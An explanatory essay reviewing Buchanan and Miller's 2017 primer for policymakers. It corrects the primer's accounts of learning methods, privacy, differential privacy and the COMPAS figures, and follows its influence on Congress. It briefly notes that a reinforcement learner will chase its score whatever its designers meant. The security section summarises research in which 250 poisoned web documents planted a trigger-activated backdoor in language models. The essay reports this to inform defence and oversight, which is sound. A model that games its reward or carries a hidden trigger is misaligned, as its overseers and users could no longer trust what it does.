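# "Machine Learning for Policymakers" (2017) by Ben Buchanan and Taylor Miller

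## The 2017 paper and how it explains machine learning

*Machine Learning for Policymakers* (2017), by Ben Buchanan and Taylor Miller, is a primer of about 45 pages for officials with no technical training. It covers machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which people program a computer to find patterns in data and apply them to new cases, instead of giving it fixed rules. The Cyber Security Project at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs published it, and the center's page for the paper gives the date as 26 June 2017.

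Buchanan was then a postdoctoral fellow in cybersecurity at the center, with a doctorate in war studies, and had just published his first book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. Miller was a second-year medical student at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai who had earlier analysed federal health policy in Washington. Their backgrounds help explain why a general primer has chapters on war and healthcare. The notes to the war chapter cite Buchanan's own writing on cyber operations. The healthcare chapter opens with the American shift towards paying doctors for keeping patients well, and Miller was then researching the prediction of patients' outcomes under that system. The University of Maryland's staff profile *Taylor Miller, MD* lists an emergency medicine resident who trained at Icahn and is very probably the same person.

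Buchanan and Miller start from the premise that generalists can understand machine learning and urgently need to. They argue that treating it as sorcery invites careless use, and they expected it to affect the work of most congressional committees before long. They first explain three kinds of learning and survey what the technology could do by 2017. They then discuss war, healthcare and policing, followed by problems that cut across all fields (access to data, privacy, bias, jobs and security), and close with seven recommendations. The explanations matter because an official who misunderstands the technology will ask the wrong questions about it.

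### Learning from labelled examples

The first explanation contrasts two ways to build a spam filter. In the older way, a programmer writes a rule that marks as spam any email whose subject contains the phrase "cheap imported drugs". The rule is easy to understand, but a spammer can evade it by writing "discounted imported drugs". In the newer way, the programmer supplies many past emails and a procedure for finding what distinguishes the spam. The program picks out many small patterns, none of them decisive alone, and scores each new email against all of them. The Belfer Center's *Technology Factsheet*, a separate short guide to the subject, centres on much the same idea, that an algorithm uses statistical patterns in old data to make predictions about data it has not seen.

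The spam filter uses supervised learning, which means it learns from examples labelled with the correct answer. Buchanan and Miller list three ingredients: labelled data, here emails that somebody has already marked as spam or not spam; a model, which has adjustable numbers called parameters; and a cost function, a formula that measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones. Training adjusts the parameters to make this error as small as possible. Buchanan and Miller compare this to finding the settings that give the least overall error on a box with thousands of knobs, where each knob is a parameter. The analogy still describes how engineers train the largest systems.

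To make this concrete they use the support vector machine, a model that separates two groups of points with a line. Each email is a dot on a graph. The program begins with a random line, works out which changes reduce the error, makes them, and repeats until no change helps. A new email then counts as spam or not depending on which side of the line it falls. (With more than two characteristics per email, as a footnote explains, the line becomes a surface in many dimensions.)

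What this account omits is the margin, the idea that distinguishes a support vector machine from other ways of drawing a line. Suppose a filter looks at one characteristic only, the number of suspicious words. Two legitimate emails have 1 and 2 such words, and two spam emails have 6 and 7. Any cut-off between 2 and 6 sorts all four correctly. The procedure in the primer, read literally, could stop at 2.1, because the error there is already zero. It would then send a legitimate email with three suspicious words to the spam folder. A support vector machine puts the cut-off at 4, as far as possible from the nearest example on either side. In general it looks for the weights w and the offset b that minimise

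½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

where xᵢ holds the characteristics of email i, yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and C is a number the engineer chooses. The sum penalises emails that fall on the wrong side of the line or too close to it. The first term favours a wide gap, because the width of the gap is 2/‖w‖. In the example w is 0.5 and the gap is 4, the whole distance from 2 to 6.

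The omission matters little for support vector machines themselves, which few officials will ever need to choose between, but it could mislead an official who is buying a system. The margin exists because a perfect score on old data does not guarantee good results on new data. A buyer can therefore ask the vendor how the system performed on cases that the engineers kept out of training. Buchanan and Miller mention such held-back data only many pages later, in a passage on privacy, though it would have fit better in their chapter on how learning works.

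### Finding groups without answers

Unsupervised learning finds structure, such as groups, in data that are not labelled with answers. Buchanan and Miller give the example of a company that wants to divide its customers into segments for advertising or pricing. The method is k-means, where k is the number of groups. The algorithm places k centre points at random, assigns each customer to the nearest centre, moves the centres and repeats the last two steps.

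For example, suppose six customers spend $10, $12, $14, $30, $34 and $38 a month, and the company asks for two groups. The random starting centres are $10 and $12.

1. The customer at $10 is nearest to the first centre, and the other five are nearest to the second.
2. Each centre moves to the average of its group. The first stays at 10 and the second moves to 25.6.
3. The customers at $12 and $14 are now closer to 10 than to 25.6, so they change groups.
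4. The centres move again, to 12 and 34. No customer changes groups after that, and the algorithm stops.

K-means reduces the sum of squared distances from each customer to the centre of their group. That sum is 563.2 after step 2 and 40 at the end.

Buchanan and Miller say the algorithm also aims to maximise the distance between each centre and the points outside its group. Standard k-means has no such separate aim, but the error is nearly harmless because reducing the spread within groups also increases the spread between them. The total spread of the six customers around their overall average of $23 is fixed at 766 (again in squared distances), and it is the sum of the spread within groups and the spread between them. When the within-group spread falls from 563.2 to 40, the between-group spread therefore rises from 202.8 to 726.

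Another sentence in the same passage seems more likely to mislead an official. Buchanan and Miller write that the algorithm discovers the groups unaided, without "any preconceived notions" of where the divisions lie. But people chose the number of groups, and they chose to measure spending rather than age or postcode. If the company asks for three groups instead of two, k-means will produce three, whether or not three kinds of customer exist. It may group the $34 customer with the one at $38 or the one at $30, depending on where the centres start, and the two results score equally well. With starting centres of 10, 12 and 34, it splits the low spenders, keeps all the high spenders together and stops, although better groupings exist. This matters little for advertising, but it would matter if an agency used such groups to decide which households to inspect and its staff took them for facts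 that the computer had discovered.

"Machine Learning for Policymakers" usefully explains how supervised and unsupervised learning can work together. Unsupervised methods can reduce the thousands of pixels in a photograph to a few features, such as the shape of the eyes and nose, which a supervised system can then use to recognise a face.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning means learning by acting and receiving rewards or penalties. The paper's examples come from DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014. In the company blog post *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) introduced a program that had to learn old Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen and the score, without being given the rules. It pressed buttons at random, recorded which sequences of moves raised the score, and came to favour them over hundreds or thousands of games.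 In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball bounced around behind the wall.

Buchanan and Miller explain the method well but get the result wrong. They write that the program beat professional players in more than three-fourths of the games it tried. According to CIO's *Google DeepMind advances AI with deep Q-network algorithm*, a news report on the research, the program achieved more than 75 per cent of a professional's level in more than half of 49 games. Buchanan and Miller seem to have mistaken the performance threshold for the share of games won. The actual result was remarkable for 2015, since one program with one set of settings learned dozens of games, but the program fell well short of beating professionals at most of them.

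Their second example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which has more possible positions than the universe has atoms. They write that AlphaGo first studied many thousands of human games and then played millions against itself, more than any person could play in a lifetime. In 2016 and 2017 it defeated the world's top players, with some moves that human players had never considered. The lesson for officials is that a computer can generate large amounts of its own training data when it can simulate the task. Few government tasks can be simulated this way, and a welfare office, for example, cannot try out a million versions of a benefit rule overnight.

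AlphaGo also used deep learning, which is machine learning with networks of many layers, each computing on the output of the one before. Buchanan and Miller present this as an architecture that can serve any of the three kinds of learning, not as a fourth kind. In image recognition, the first layer receives pixels and detects simple features such as edges. Later layers combine edges into shapes and shapes into parts, and the last layer identifies the object. Buchanan and Miller also cite DeepMind's use of networks trained on historical readings from thousands of sensors, which improved the efficiency of cooling in Google's data centres by 40 per cent.

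### Does data matter more than the algorithm?

The primer's boldest technical claim is that the amount of training data affects accuracy more than the choice of method. The evidence is an experiment by two Microsoft researchers, Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*. They blanked out words that people often confuse, such as "to", "too" and "two", or "then" and "than", in ordinary text and had a program choose the right one from the context.

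Until then, researchers had trained such programs on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill collected a billion, from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, and trained four simple learning methods on increasingly large portions of them. They tested each method on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, which they had kept out of the training text. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with every tenfold increase in data and was still rising at a billion words. For "among" and "between", one of the harder pairs, it rose from 82 per cent with a million words to 90 per cent with a billion.

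Banko and Brill compared five methods in a companion paper from the same year, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*. The result that best supports the primer is that the worst method with about 20 million words beat the best method with one million. But a very simple method that was among the best at a million words was the worst at a billion, so the choice of method still mattered even with plenty of data. They also sorted a sample of the mistakes that one method made after training on the full billion words. More data might have fixed 57 per cent of them. Another 42 per cent came from sentences where the nearby words were not enough to determine the answer, so the program needed a better way of reading the sentence.

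Another limit, probably the most important one for policymakers, is that very few tasks come with free labels, as Banko and Brill acknowledge. This one does, because any well-edited text already contains the right word. Banko and Brill tried to get around the limit by having ten classifiers label new text wherever all ten agreed. For "among" and "between", accuracy rose by about 1.5 percentage points, then fell back as more self-labelled text was added. The alternative is to pay people, and their companion paper put the labour cost of checking grammatical tags on a billion words at $15 million, without any shortcuts to reduce the work.

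Buchanan and Miller partly acknowledge this. Right after their sweeping claim, they make a narrower one, that for some problems a decent algorithm with a lot of relevant data outperforms a great algorithm with little or poor data. The experiment supports this narrower claim. They also note that many public policy problems have little accessible data, and that some of it comes only from expensive in-person interviews. So the finding holds most firmly where correct answers are available without extra work, which is seldom true for a government department. More records will not help a department much if nobody knows which past decisions were right.

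### Where the primer drew the limits, and what it left out

The primer borrows a rule of thumb about what machines could do from Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team and later led AI at the Chinese company Baidu. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) proposed that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Ng's examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online. But Ng added that supervised learning needs huge amounts of data, such as tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio for a speech recogniser. This was a mainstream view. Ng told a Stanford audience that AI was "still extremely limited" compared with human intelligence, as the Stanford Graduate School of Business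 (2017) reported three months before the primer appeared.

Buchanan and Miller add that machine learning improves much faster at some tasks than at others, even when people find the tasks equally hard. At the time, it was better at recognising parts of images than at relating words to concepts. It did badly when it had little data or had to apply an idea from one setting to another.

By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had sought for generations. An official in 2017 would surely have read Ng's rule as a rough limit on what AI could do. It is useless as a limit now, although it is still strictly true, because it describes only what AI can automate, not what it can't. AI is now good with words and concepts, which used to be a weakness, and a single model can work on law, programming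 and chemistry. The warning about uneven progress has held up best. AI also still needs a lot of data, but developers now supply most of it once, in training, and a user can often get a new task done with a few examples or none.

Much of that change goes back to "Attention Is All You Need," which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, posted on arXiv in June 2017, the same month the primer appeared. It introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They tested it on translation, where Buchanan and Miller had just highlighted Google's recent gains. Nobody could fairly expect a primer for officials to have covered the paper. Language models support the claim about data better than Banko and Brill's own experiment did. Such a model trains by predicting the next piece of a text, and the text supplies the answer, so nearly everything people have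 written can be used for training without anyone labeling it.

The primer also has no section on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers actually have, and timing explains this omission less well than the first. Buchanan and Miller come closest in a passage on explaining algorithms' decisions, where they describe a program that researchers had trained to tell huskies from wolves. It had learned to label any picture with snow in the background a wolf. They rightly conclude that a program may be doing something quite different from what its developers understand, but they treat this only as a reason to want explanations. They could also have raised alignment when they explained reinforcement learning, since an agent that learns only from a score will pursue the score, whatever its designers meant it to represent. They close by calling machine learning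 "perhaps, the ultimate tool", whose promise and peril depend on the people who build and use it. They therefore see the dangers as misuse, carelessness and attack, and barely consider that a system might work against the wishes of careful, well-meaning builders.

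## What the paper says about privacy, fairness and security

Buchanan and Miller spend much of their chapter on privacy, fairness and security discussing misuse, carelessness and attacks. Their explanations are mostly sound, but they handle evidence less well. On the most important case, a risk score that American courts use on defendants, they report the opposite of what the data show.

### Re-identification

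On privacy, Buchanan and Miller mainly warn that removing names from a dataset does not make the people in it anonymous. In one of their examples, Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers in 2006 and offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. The records held only ratings and dates. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, described a program that compares what an outsider knows about someone's viewing with every record. A match on an obscure film counts for more than a match on a popular one, and the program accepts the best record only if it fits much better than the next best. An outsider who has eight ratings, two of them wrong, and dates accurate to within two weeks can single out 99 per cent of the records. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days are enough for 68 per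 cent.

They then tried the program on real people who had posted ratings on the Internet Movie Database. Buchanan and Miller report that this identified Netflix users but don't say how many. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested only a few dozen people, because the site's terms restricted automated collection, and identified two. Both matches were very strong, at 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next-best record, and one of them exposed a person's apparent politics. Narayanan and Shmatikov call this a proof of concept, which seems right, because the test showed that the attack works but not how many people it would identify.

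In an older case, a Massachusetts state commission released health insurance records without names, and the governor, William Weld, assured the public that they were anonymous. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, matched the records with the voter list for Cambridge, found Weld's and mailed them to his office. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, explains that two genders, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of birth dates give 365,000 combinations. The list held only 54,805 voters, so most voters had a unique combination and could be identified by it.

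The epidemiologist Barth-Jones (2012) re-examined the case in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* and objected that voter lists omit unregistered residents. Cambridge had nearly 100,000 residents, according to Techdirt's *Protected To Death* (2012), which summarizes his argument. If an unregistered man had shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code, the match would have been unreliable, and nobody could have known this from the voter list. Barth-Jones calls the mistake of treating such a list as complete "the myth of the perfect population register", as quoted by IAPP (2012), an association of privacy professionals. Sweeney did find the right man, so the objection is about how often the method would work on ordinary people.

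Buchanan and Miller write that 87 per cent of Americans can be identified from their date of birth, gender and ZIP code, which is the most quoted number in the privacy chapter. The Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project* words this more carefully, saying that 216 million of 248 million people had characteristics that "likely made them unique". Identifying a unique person still requires a list with names on it. The figure may also be too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61 per cent for the 1990 census and 63 per cent for 2000. Golle could not explain the difference from 87 per cent, but suspected the 1990 tables, some of which gave ages by ZIP code only in five-year bands.

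A calculation in American Scientist (2014) suggests how the figure could be as high as 87 per cent. If 5,000 people have birth dates spread evenly over 36,500 days, about 4,360 of them, or 87 per cent, have a birth date that no one else in the group has. Real populations are concentrated in some age groups and ZIP codes, which lowers the percentage.

A later test by Sweeney's team gives a better idea of what an attacker would achieve. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that 579 volunteers in a genome project had given all three details, and that the team put names to 241 of them, or 42 per cent, nearly all correctly. That is about half the figure in the primer but still far too high for anyone who publishes medical data. Buchanan and Miller do not mention a simple remedy. In Golle's tables, replacing the full date of birth with the year cuts the share of unique people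 from 63.3 per cent to 0.2 per cent. This does little for data like Netflix's, where any film can help identify a person.

### Differential privacy

For such data Buchanan and Miller recommend differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an algorithm outputs. They leave out the mathematics, but the definition is short. An algorithm M, which must involve some randomness, is ε-differentially private if

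Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs. A small ε means that the output would have been almost as likely without that person's data. At ε = 0 the output does not depend on the data at all, which is perfectly private and useless.

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever evaded tax. Each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they toss again and answer yes or no according to the second toss. An evader says yes with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾, and an honest taxpayer with probability ¼. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one as from the other, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

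The survey can still estimate the share of evaders. If 300 of 1,000 people are evaders, about 225 of them will say yes, along with 175 of the other 700, or 40 per cent in total. Because the analyst knows the odds of the coin flips, doubling that share and subtracting 50 percentage points recovers the true 30 per cent. The coins add a typical error of 2.7 percentage points with 1,000 people, but only 0.9 with 10,000. Protecting privacy this way therefore reduces accuracy less in large datasets, which suits national statistics offices better than small clinics.

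Buchanan and Miller overstate the protection when they write that the output "cannot be used to learn information about any particular individual". If one person in ten evades tax, a respondent's yes raises the chance that they are an evader from 10 to 25 per cent. If they flip the coins again and give a second yes to the same question, the chance rises to 50 per cent. These privacy losses add up, so an official whose supplier promises differential privacy should ask what ε is and how many times the supplier will use the same data.

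Language models have made the problem more pressing, because they can memorise passages from their training text and repeat them. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters trained from scratch with differential privacy, at an ε of no more than 2 (plus a tiny allowance for failure). The researchers gave it the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages from its training data, and found no sign that it had memorised what came next. But it performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee applies to each passage of 1,024 tokens, not to each person, so someone whose address appears in hundreds of passages gets much less protection. Buchanan and Miller were right to back the technique, but it still makes language models perform considerably worse.

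### Bias and explanations

Buchanan and Miller list four ways in which an algorithm can become biased. Its training data may not represent the people the algorithm will assess. It may learn to imitate biased decisions accurately. A British medical school's screening program, for example, copied an admissions board that had turned away qualified women and minority applicants, and would have scored well on a test of accuracy against the board's past decisions. An algorithm may also learn bad rules because its developers trained it poorly. Finally, people may misapply a good algorithm, for example by using it where it overlooks a small group.

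Buchanan and Miller hope that explainability, the degree to which people can understand why a system produced a result, will help expose such problems. They give the example of a program that mistook huskies for wolves whenever there was snow in the picture. A tool called LIME exposed this flaw. It hides parts of an image, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to show which parts mattered.

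Buchanan and Miller do not mention that LIME's inventors, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, created the fault on purpose by picking training pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed the program's predictions to 27 students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the program before they saw the explanations, and only three did afterwards. This is decent evidence that explanations help trained people notice a crude fault, but much weaker evidence that they would help a judge notice a subtle one.

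### The COMPAS figures

That judge might be reading a score from COMPAS, a Northpointe product that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in 2016 that the scores draw on 137 questions and that the company keeps the exact calculation secret. Its reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and looked for new arrests within two years. In Buchanan and Miller's summary of the result, African Americans labelled high risk were "much less likely to commit another crime than high risk whites".

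The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* contradict this. "High risk" here means any score above the company's "low" band.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| High risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 805 / 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.5% |
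| Predictive value | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 / 854 = 59.1% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend who had been labelled high risk. It was almost twice as high for Black defendants, which was ProPublica's central finding. The predictive value is the share of people labelled high risk who did reoffend. It was slightly higher for Black defendants, as ProPublica noted. Buchanan and Miller described the gap in the false positive rate as a gap in predictive value.

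Hurd and Kelly (2018) made a similar mistake in *Rise of the Machines*, a House subcommittee paper. They wrote that the African Americans labelled high risk were later found not to have committed another crime, but 63 per cent of them had a new arrest.

The slip matters because the two measures support opposite sides of the dispute. Northpointe replied to ProPublica that a high-risk label means about the same thing for both groups, and the predictive values support this. Readers of the primer would conclude that COMPAS fails this test too, and that a better-made product would solve the problem. Four months before the primer appeared, the statistician Chouldechova (2017) had shown in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a better-made product would not solve it.

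The proof is one line of arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the predictive value, FPR the false positive rate, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

Out of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags (1 − FNR)pN of them. For each person correctly flagged, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Dividing the total number wrongly flagged by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the formula.

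In the Broward data, p was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. A hypothetical score might treat both groups alike in two respects: 60 per cent of those it labels high risk reoffend, and it labels 65 per cent of reoffenders high risk. The formula then gives a false positive rate of 45 per cent for Black defendants and 28 per cent for white ones. The rate for Black defendants could be lowered to 28 per cent if the score identified only 40 per cent of Black reoffenders. Alternatively, the score could still identify 65 per cent but label Black defendants high risk on stronger evidence, so that 71 per cent of those labelled reoffended, compared with 60 per cent of white defendants given the same label. Northpointe could then no longer say that the label means the same for everyone. As long as p differs between the groups and predictions are imperfect, these three rates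 cannot all be equal across them.

Buchanan and Miller rightly tell officials to expect a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but they miss the trade-off between different kinds of fairness, which engineers cannot settle for an agency. The right choice probably depends on how the agency uses the model's scores. Chouldechova shows that unequal false positive rates do harm when a high score brings a harsher penalty, and notes that some agencies use scores to decide who gets help, in which case a high score may be a benefit.

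Two weaknesses in the data complicate the dispute. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited (2019)* found a processing error that inflated the overall reoffending rate to 45.1 per cent instead of 36.2. Correcting it changes the predictive values but barely changes the false positive rates, so the gap that ProPublica reported remains. The second weakness, which is harder to correct, is that "reoffending" here means a new arrest. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in reoffending rates results from bias. Northpointe's defence would then be weaker than it looks, since equal predictive values would only mean that the score predicts arrests equally well.

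### Bail, parity and Santa Cruz

Buchanan and Miller misdescribe other work on fairness too. They present a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues as an attempt to solve racial bias in sentencing, with an algorithm that can cut crime by 25 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by 42 per cent without more crime. The study was about bail decisions, in which judges choose whether to hold someone before trial, and the figures come from a simulation on past cases in New York City. "Crime" in the main results chiefly meant failure to appear in court. The researchers compared strict judges with lenient ones to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. The work is careful, but no court had tried the algorithm, and a reader of the primer could easily think that one had.

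Buchanan and Miller get Cynthia Dwork's position half right. Dwork and colleagues argued in "Fairness through Awareness" (2012) that hiding race from an algorithm does not make it fair, as the paper reports. Buchanan and Miller add that Dwork's framework ensures statistical parity, meaning that each group receives a given label in the same proportion, but Dwork and colleagues treat parity as insufficient. An employer could interview equal shares of two groups, choosing the best candidates from one and the worst from the other, and then cite the second group's failures as proof that it deserved no better. They mainly propose that an algorithm should treat similar individuals similarly, and they add parity for cases that call for it. Risk scores probably don't call for it. In Broward County the score labelled 59 per cent of Black defendants and 35 per cent of white defendants high risk, and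 Chouldechova finds it hard to justify forcing those shares to be equal.

"Machine Learning for Policymakers" presents Santa Cruz, California, as a success for predictive policing. Police there used an algorithm to pick the fifteen squares of the city, each 150 metres across, where crime was most likely. Buchanan and Miller write that burglaries fell by 14 per cent afterwards. Readers cannot trace this claim, because the footnote cites a paper by Emma Pierson, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel on a different subject, a statistical test for discrimination. Even with a good source, the fall would be weak evidence that the algorithm worked unless it was compared with changes in similar cities, since burglary rates move for many reasons.

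Buchanan and Miller mention that predictive policing programs may target minority neighbourhoods, and they illustrate the problem with New York rather than Santa Cruz. The risk is the same in both cities, because police record more crime where they patrol more, and an algorithm that learns from those records will send them back to the same areas. In June 2020 Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing, largely out of concern about racial bias.

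### Attacks on learning systems

On security, Buchanan and Miller describe two kinds of attack that ordinary software does not face, using spam as the example for both. An exploratory attack finds and exploits weaknesses in an already trained system. If a filter considers only dictionary words, spammers can get past it by misspelling words slightly. In a causative attack, also called poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the system learns something wrong. Spammers might get a filter to accept hundreds of messages about cheap imported drugs as legitimate, so that it later lets the real advertisements through. Buchanan and Miller warn that programs that keep retraining on incoming data are especially vulnerable.

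The distinction between exploratory attacks and poisoning is still useful because the defences differ. The operator can respond to an exploratory attack by watching how people use the system and repairing it. But poisoning may happen months before anyone uses the system, in data the operator did not write.

Language models learn from text that anybody can post on the web. For years researchers assumed that size protected large models, because an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, an impossible amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500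 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

Attacks with 100 documents failed, but attacks with 250 worked on models of every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. If the attacker had needed 0.1 per cent, a share used in earlier research, attacking the same model would have taken about 155,000 documents.

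Buchanan and Miller's warning proved correct, and the danger turned out to be greater than they could have known. In these experiments, large amounts of good text did not offset the bad, as a reader might have expected from their emphasis on the value of more data. Planting text in a training set also looks feasible. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that text left in public comment sections could survive developers' filters on about 0.13 per cent of crawled web pages.

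This evidence has limits. Gibberish is only a nuisance, and Anthropic cautions that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as ignoring safety rules, which earlier work had found harder to plant. In one of the tests by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor. The number of poisoned documents needed may not always be constant, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning (2026)* found that a model's sensitivity to poisoning varies with its size and how far it has been trained.

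Buchanan and Miller advised building security in from the start, which is right but gives an official little to act on. It would be more useful to ask a supplier where the training data came from and who could have altered them.

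## From recommendations to the AI triad, 2017 to 2021

Buchanan and Miller close their primer with seven recommendations. Nearly all of them concern what governments should do themselves, and very few concern what they should demand of companies. In short, governments should:

1. study how far systems already in use reinforce bias, including the algorithms that inform sentencing;
2. study the ethics and effects of future uses, above all in war, before they rush to deploy them;
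3. encourage industries to share data, and regularly make open data a condition of grants;
4. hire people to publish government data and to use it inside government;
5. widen access to machine learning education, starting in high school, and pay for research;
6. encourage technology that protects privacy and security;
7. study whether explainable systems are feasible for certain high-priority uses.

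On privacy and security, Buchanan and Miller write that they "do not advocate regulation of machine learning programs". In the same sentence they say it is vital to keep data private and algorithms transparent "as much as possible", but they don't explain who would ensure this without regulation. They probably oppose a general law on machine learning but would hold the government's own systems to a higher standard.

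Buchanan and Miller's treatment of explanations fits that reading. They argue that a program that detects cancer may not need to give reasons, because what matters is whether it finds the cancer. A program that informs prison sentences almost certainly should, because reasons help make a decision fair and make it look fair. Without wide confidence in such decisions, the public may stop trusting machine learning. They could have added that no test can show whether a sentence was right, the way a biopsy can for a cancer diagnosis.

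The contrast is slightly too simple, though. Buchanan and Miller write earlier in the primer that a doctor would trust a diagnosis more if the algorithm could explain it. A medical program can also go wrong in the same way as the one that mistook huskies for wolves. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays could identify which hospital had taken an image, and that it often did worse on images from hospitals outside its training data. For such a program, a trial at a new hospital is probably more useful than an explanation.

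Their advice on data came closest to becoming law. President Trump signed the OPEN Government Data Act in January 2019, as part of a larger law on the use of evidence in policymaking. The act requires federal agencies to publish their non-sensitive data in machine-readable form by default and to appoint chief data officers. Buchanan and Miller had recommended hiring people for such work, with San Diego's chief data scientist as a model. But the primer cannot have prompted the law, because members of Congress introduced the bill in March 2017, three months before the primer came out. In August 2022, the White House told agencies to make the data behind federally funded research papers free to the public. This resembles the primer's advice about grants, but it extended a policy from 2013.

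### Who read the primer

Few responses to the primer are on record, and there seem to be no published reviews. The clearest praise came seven years later from Gregory Allen, a friend of Buchanan's who had also written for the Belfer Center in 2017. Introducing Buchanan at an event in Washington, Allen said that the paper "still holds up surprisingly well", according to the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Buchanan was more modest, pointing out that neither the primer nor Allen's paper mentions the transformer, which he mistakenly said did not yet exist.

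Allen's own paper, written with Taniel Chan, had more visible influence. The Belfer Center published their *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* in July 2017. It argues that AI could transform national security as much as nuclear weapons or aircraft did, whereas the primer, like the center's later and shorter fact sheet, mainly explains the technology. Analysts have more reason to cite an argument than an explanation. The Congressional Research Service's survey of the subject, published the next spring and also titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), cites Allen and Chan in ten of its 218 notes and the primer in none.

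On 18 April 2018, Buchanan testified before a House subcommittee on information technology and mentioned the paper when he introduced himself.

### What had changed in ten months

In *Prepared Testimony*, the written version of that statement, Buchanan described modern AI as resting on "a triad of pillars": data, computing power and learning algorithms. The primer's introduction had already credited AI's successes to the same combination in a single sentence. In the same month as the testimony, the Congressional Research Service also used nearly the same three factors to explain the boom in AI, citing a 2016 report from the Obama White House.

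Buchanan still ranked data first, telling the subcommittee that its role was the most vital to understand for many policy purposes. He cited Banko and Brill's experiment, as the primer had, to support the claim that more data generally makes a system more effective. But he went straight on to the harm that collecting data can do, which made data a natural priority for someone worried about privacy. He warned that hackers may steal it, that the people who hold it may misuse it, and that someone may reuse it for a purpose its subjects never expected.

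The main addition was AI safety, which Buchanan defined as keeping deployed systems aligned with their designers' original interests and free of unanticipated threats. He said that this had nothing to do with "Terminator scenarios", and that researchers had barely begun to study the problem. His main reference was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. This material was available a year before the primer, but Buchanan seems to have recognized its importance only afterwards.

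In September 2018 the subcommittee's leaders, Hurd and Kelly, published their own paper on AI. They cite Buchanan's testimony in five notes, on privacy, jobs and cybersecurity. They quote his list of privacy risks and report his view that companies need stricter safeguards. They contrast this with the views of two other witnesses, who wanted separate rules for separate applications, and decide to ask agencies to review existing privacy laws. On jobs, they cite his concern about automation and use the two studies he had mentioned, including an Oxford estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk.

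Hurd and Kelly changed Buchanan's point about cybersecurity. He had said it was uncertain whether automation would give a decisive advantage to hackers or to defenders. They cite him to support the claim that America must stay competitive in AI so as not to lose any decisive advantage to other countries. His warning about safety had even less effect. The four challenges in the House paper are the workforce, privacy, bias and malicious use, and none of them covers systems that go wrong when well-meaning people use them. The paper does ask for common standards to measure the safety of AI products before any new regulation.

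It is hard to say how much further this influence went. In 2020 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, worked with Hurd and Kelly on a series of papers that built on the House paper, but by then Buchanan was one of many people contributing to the discussion.

### The AI triad

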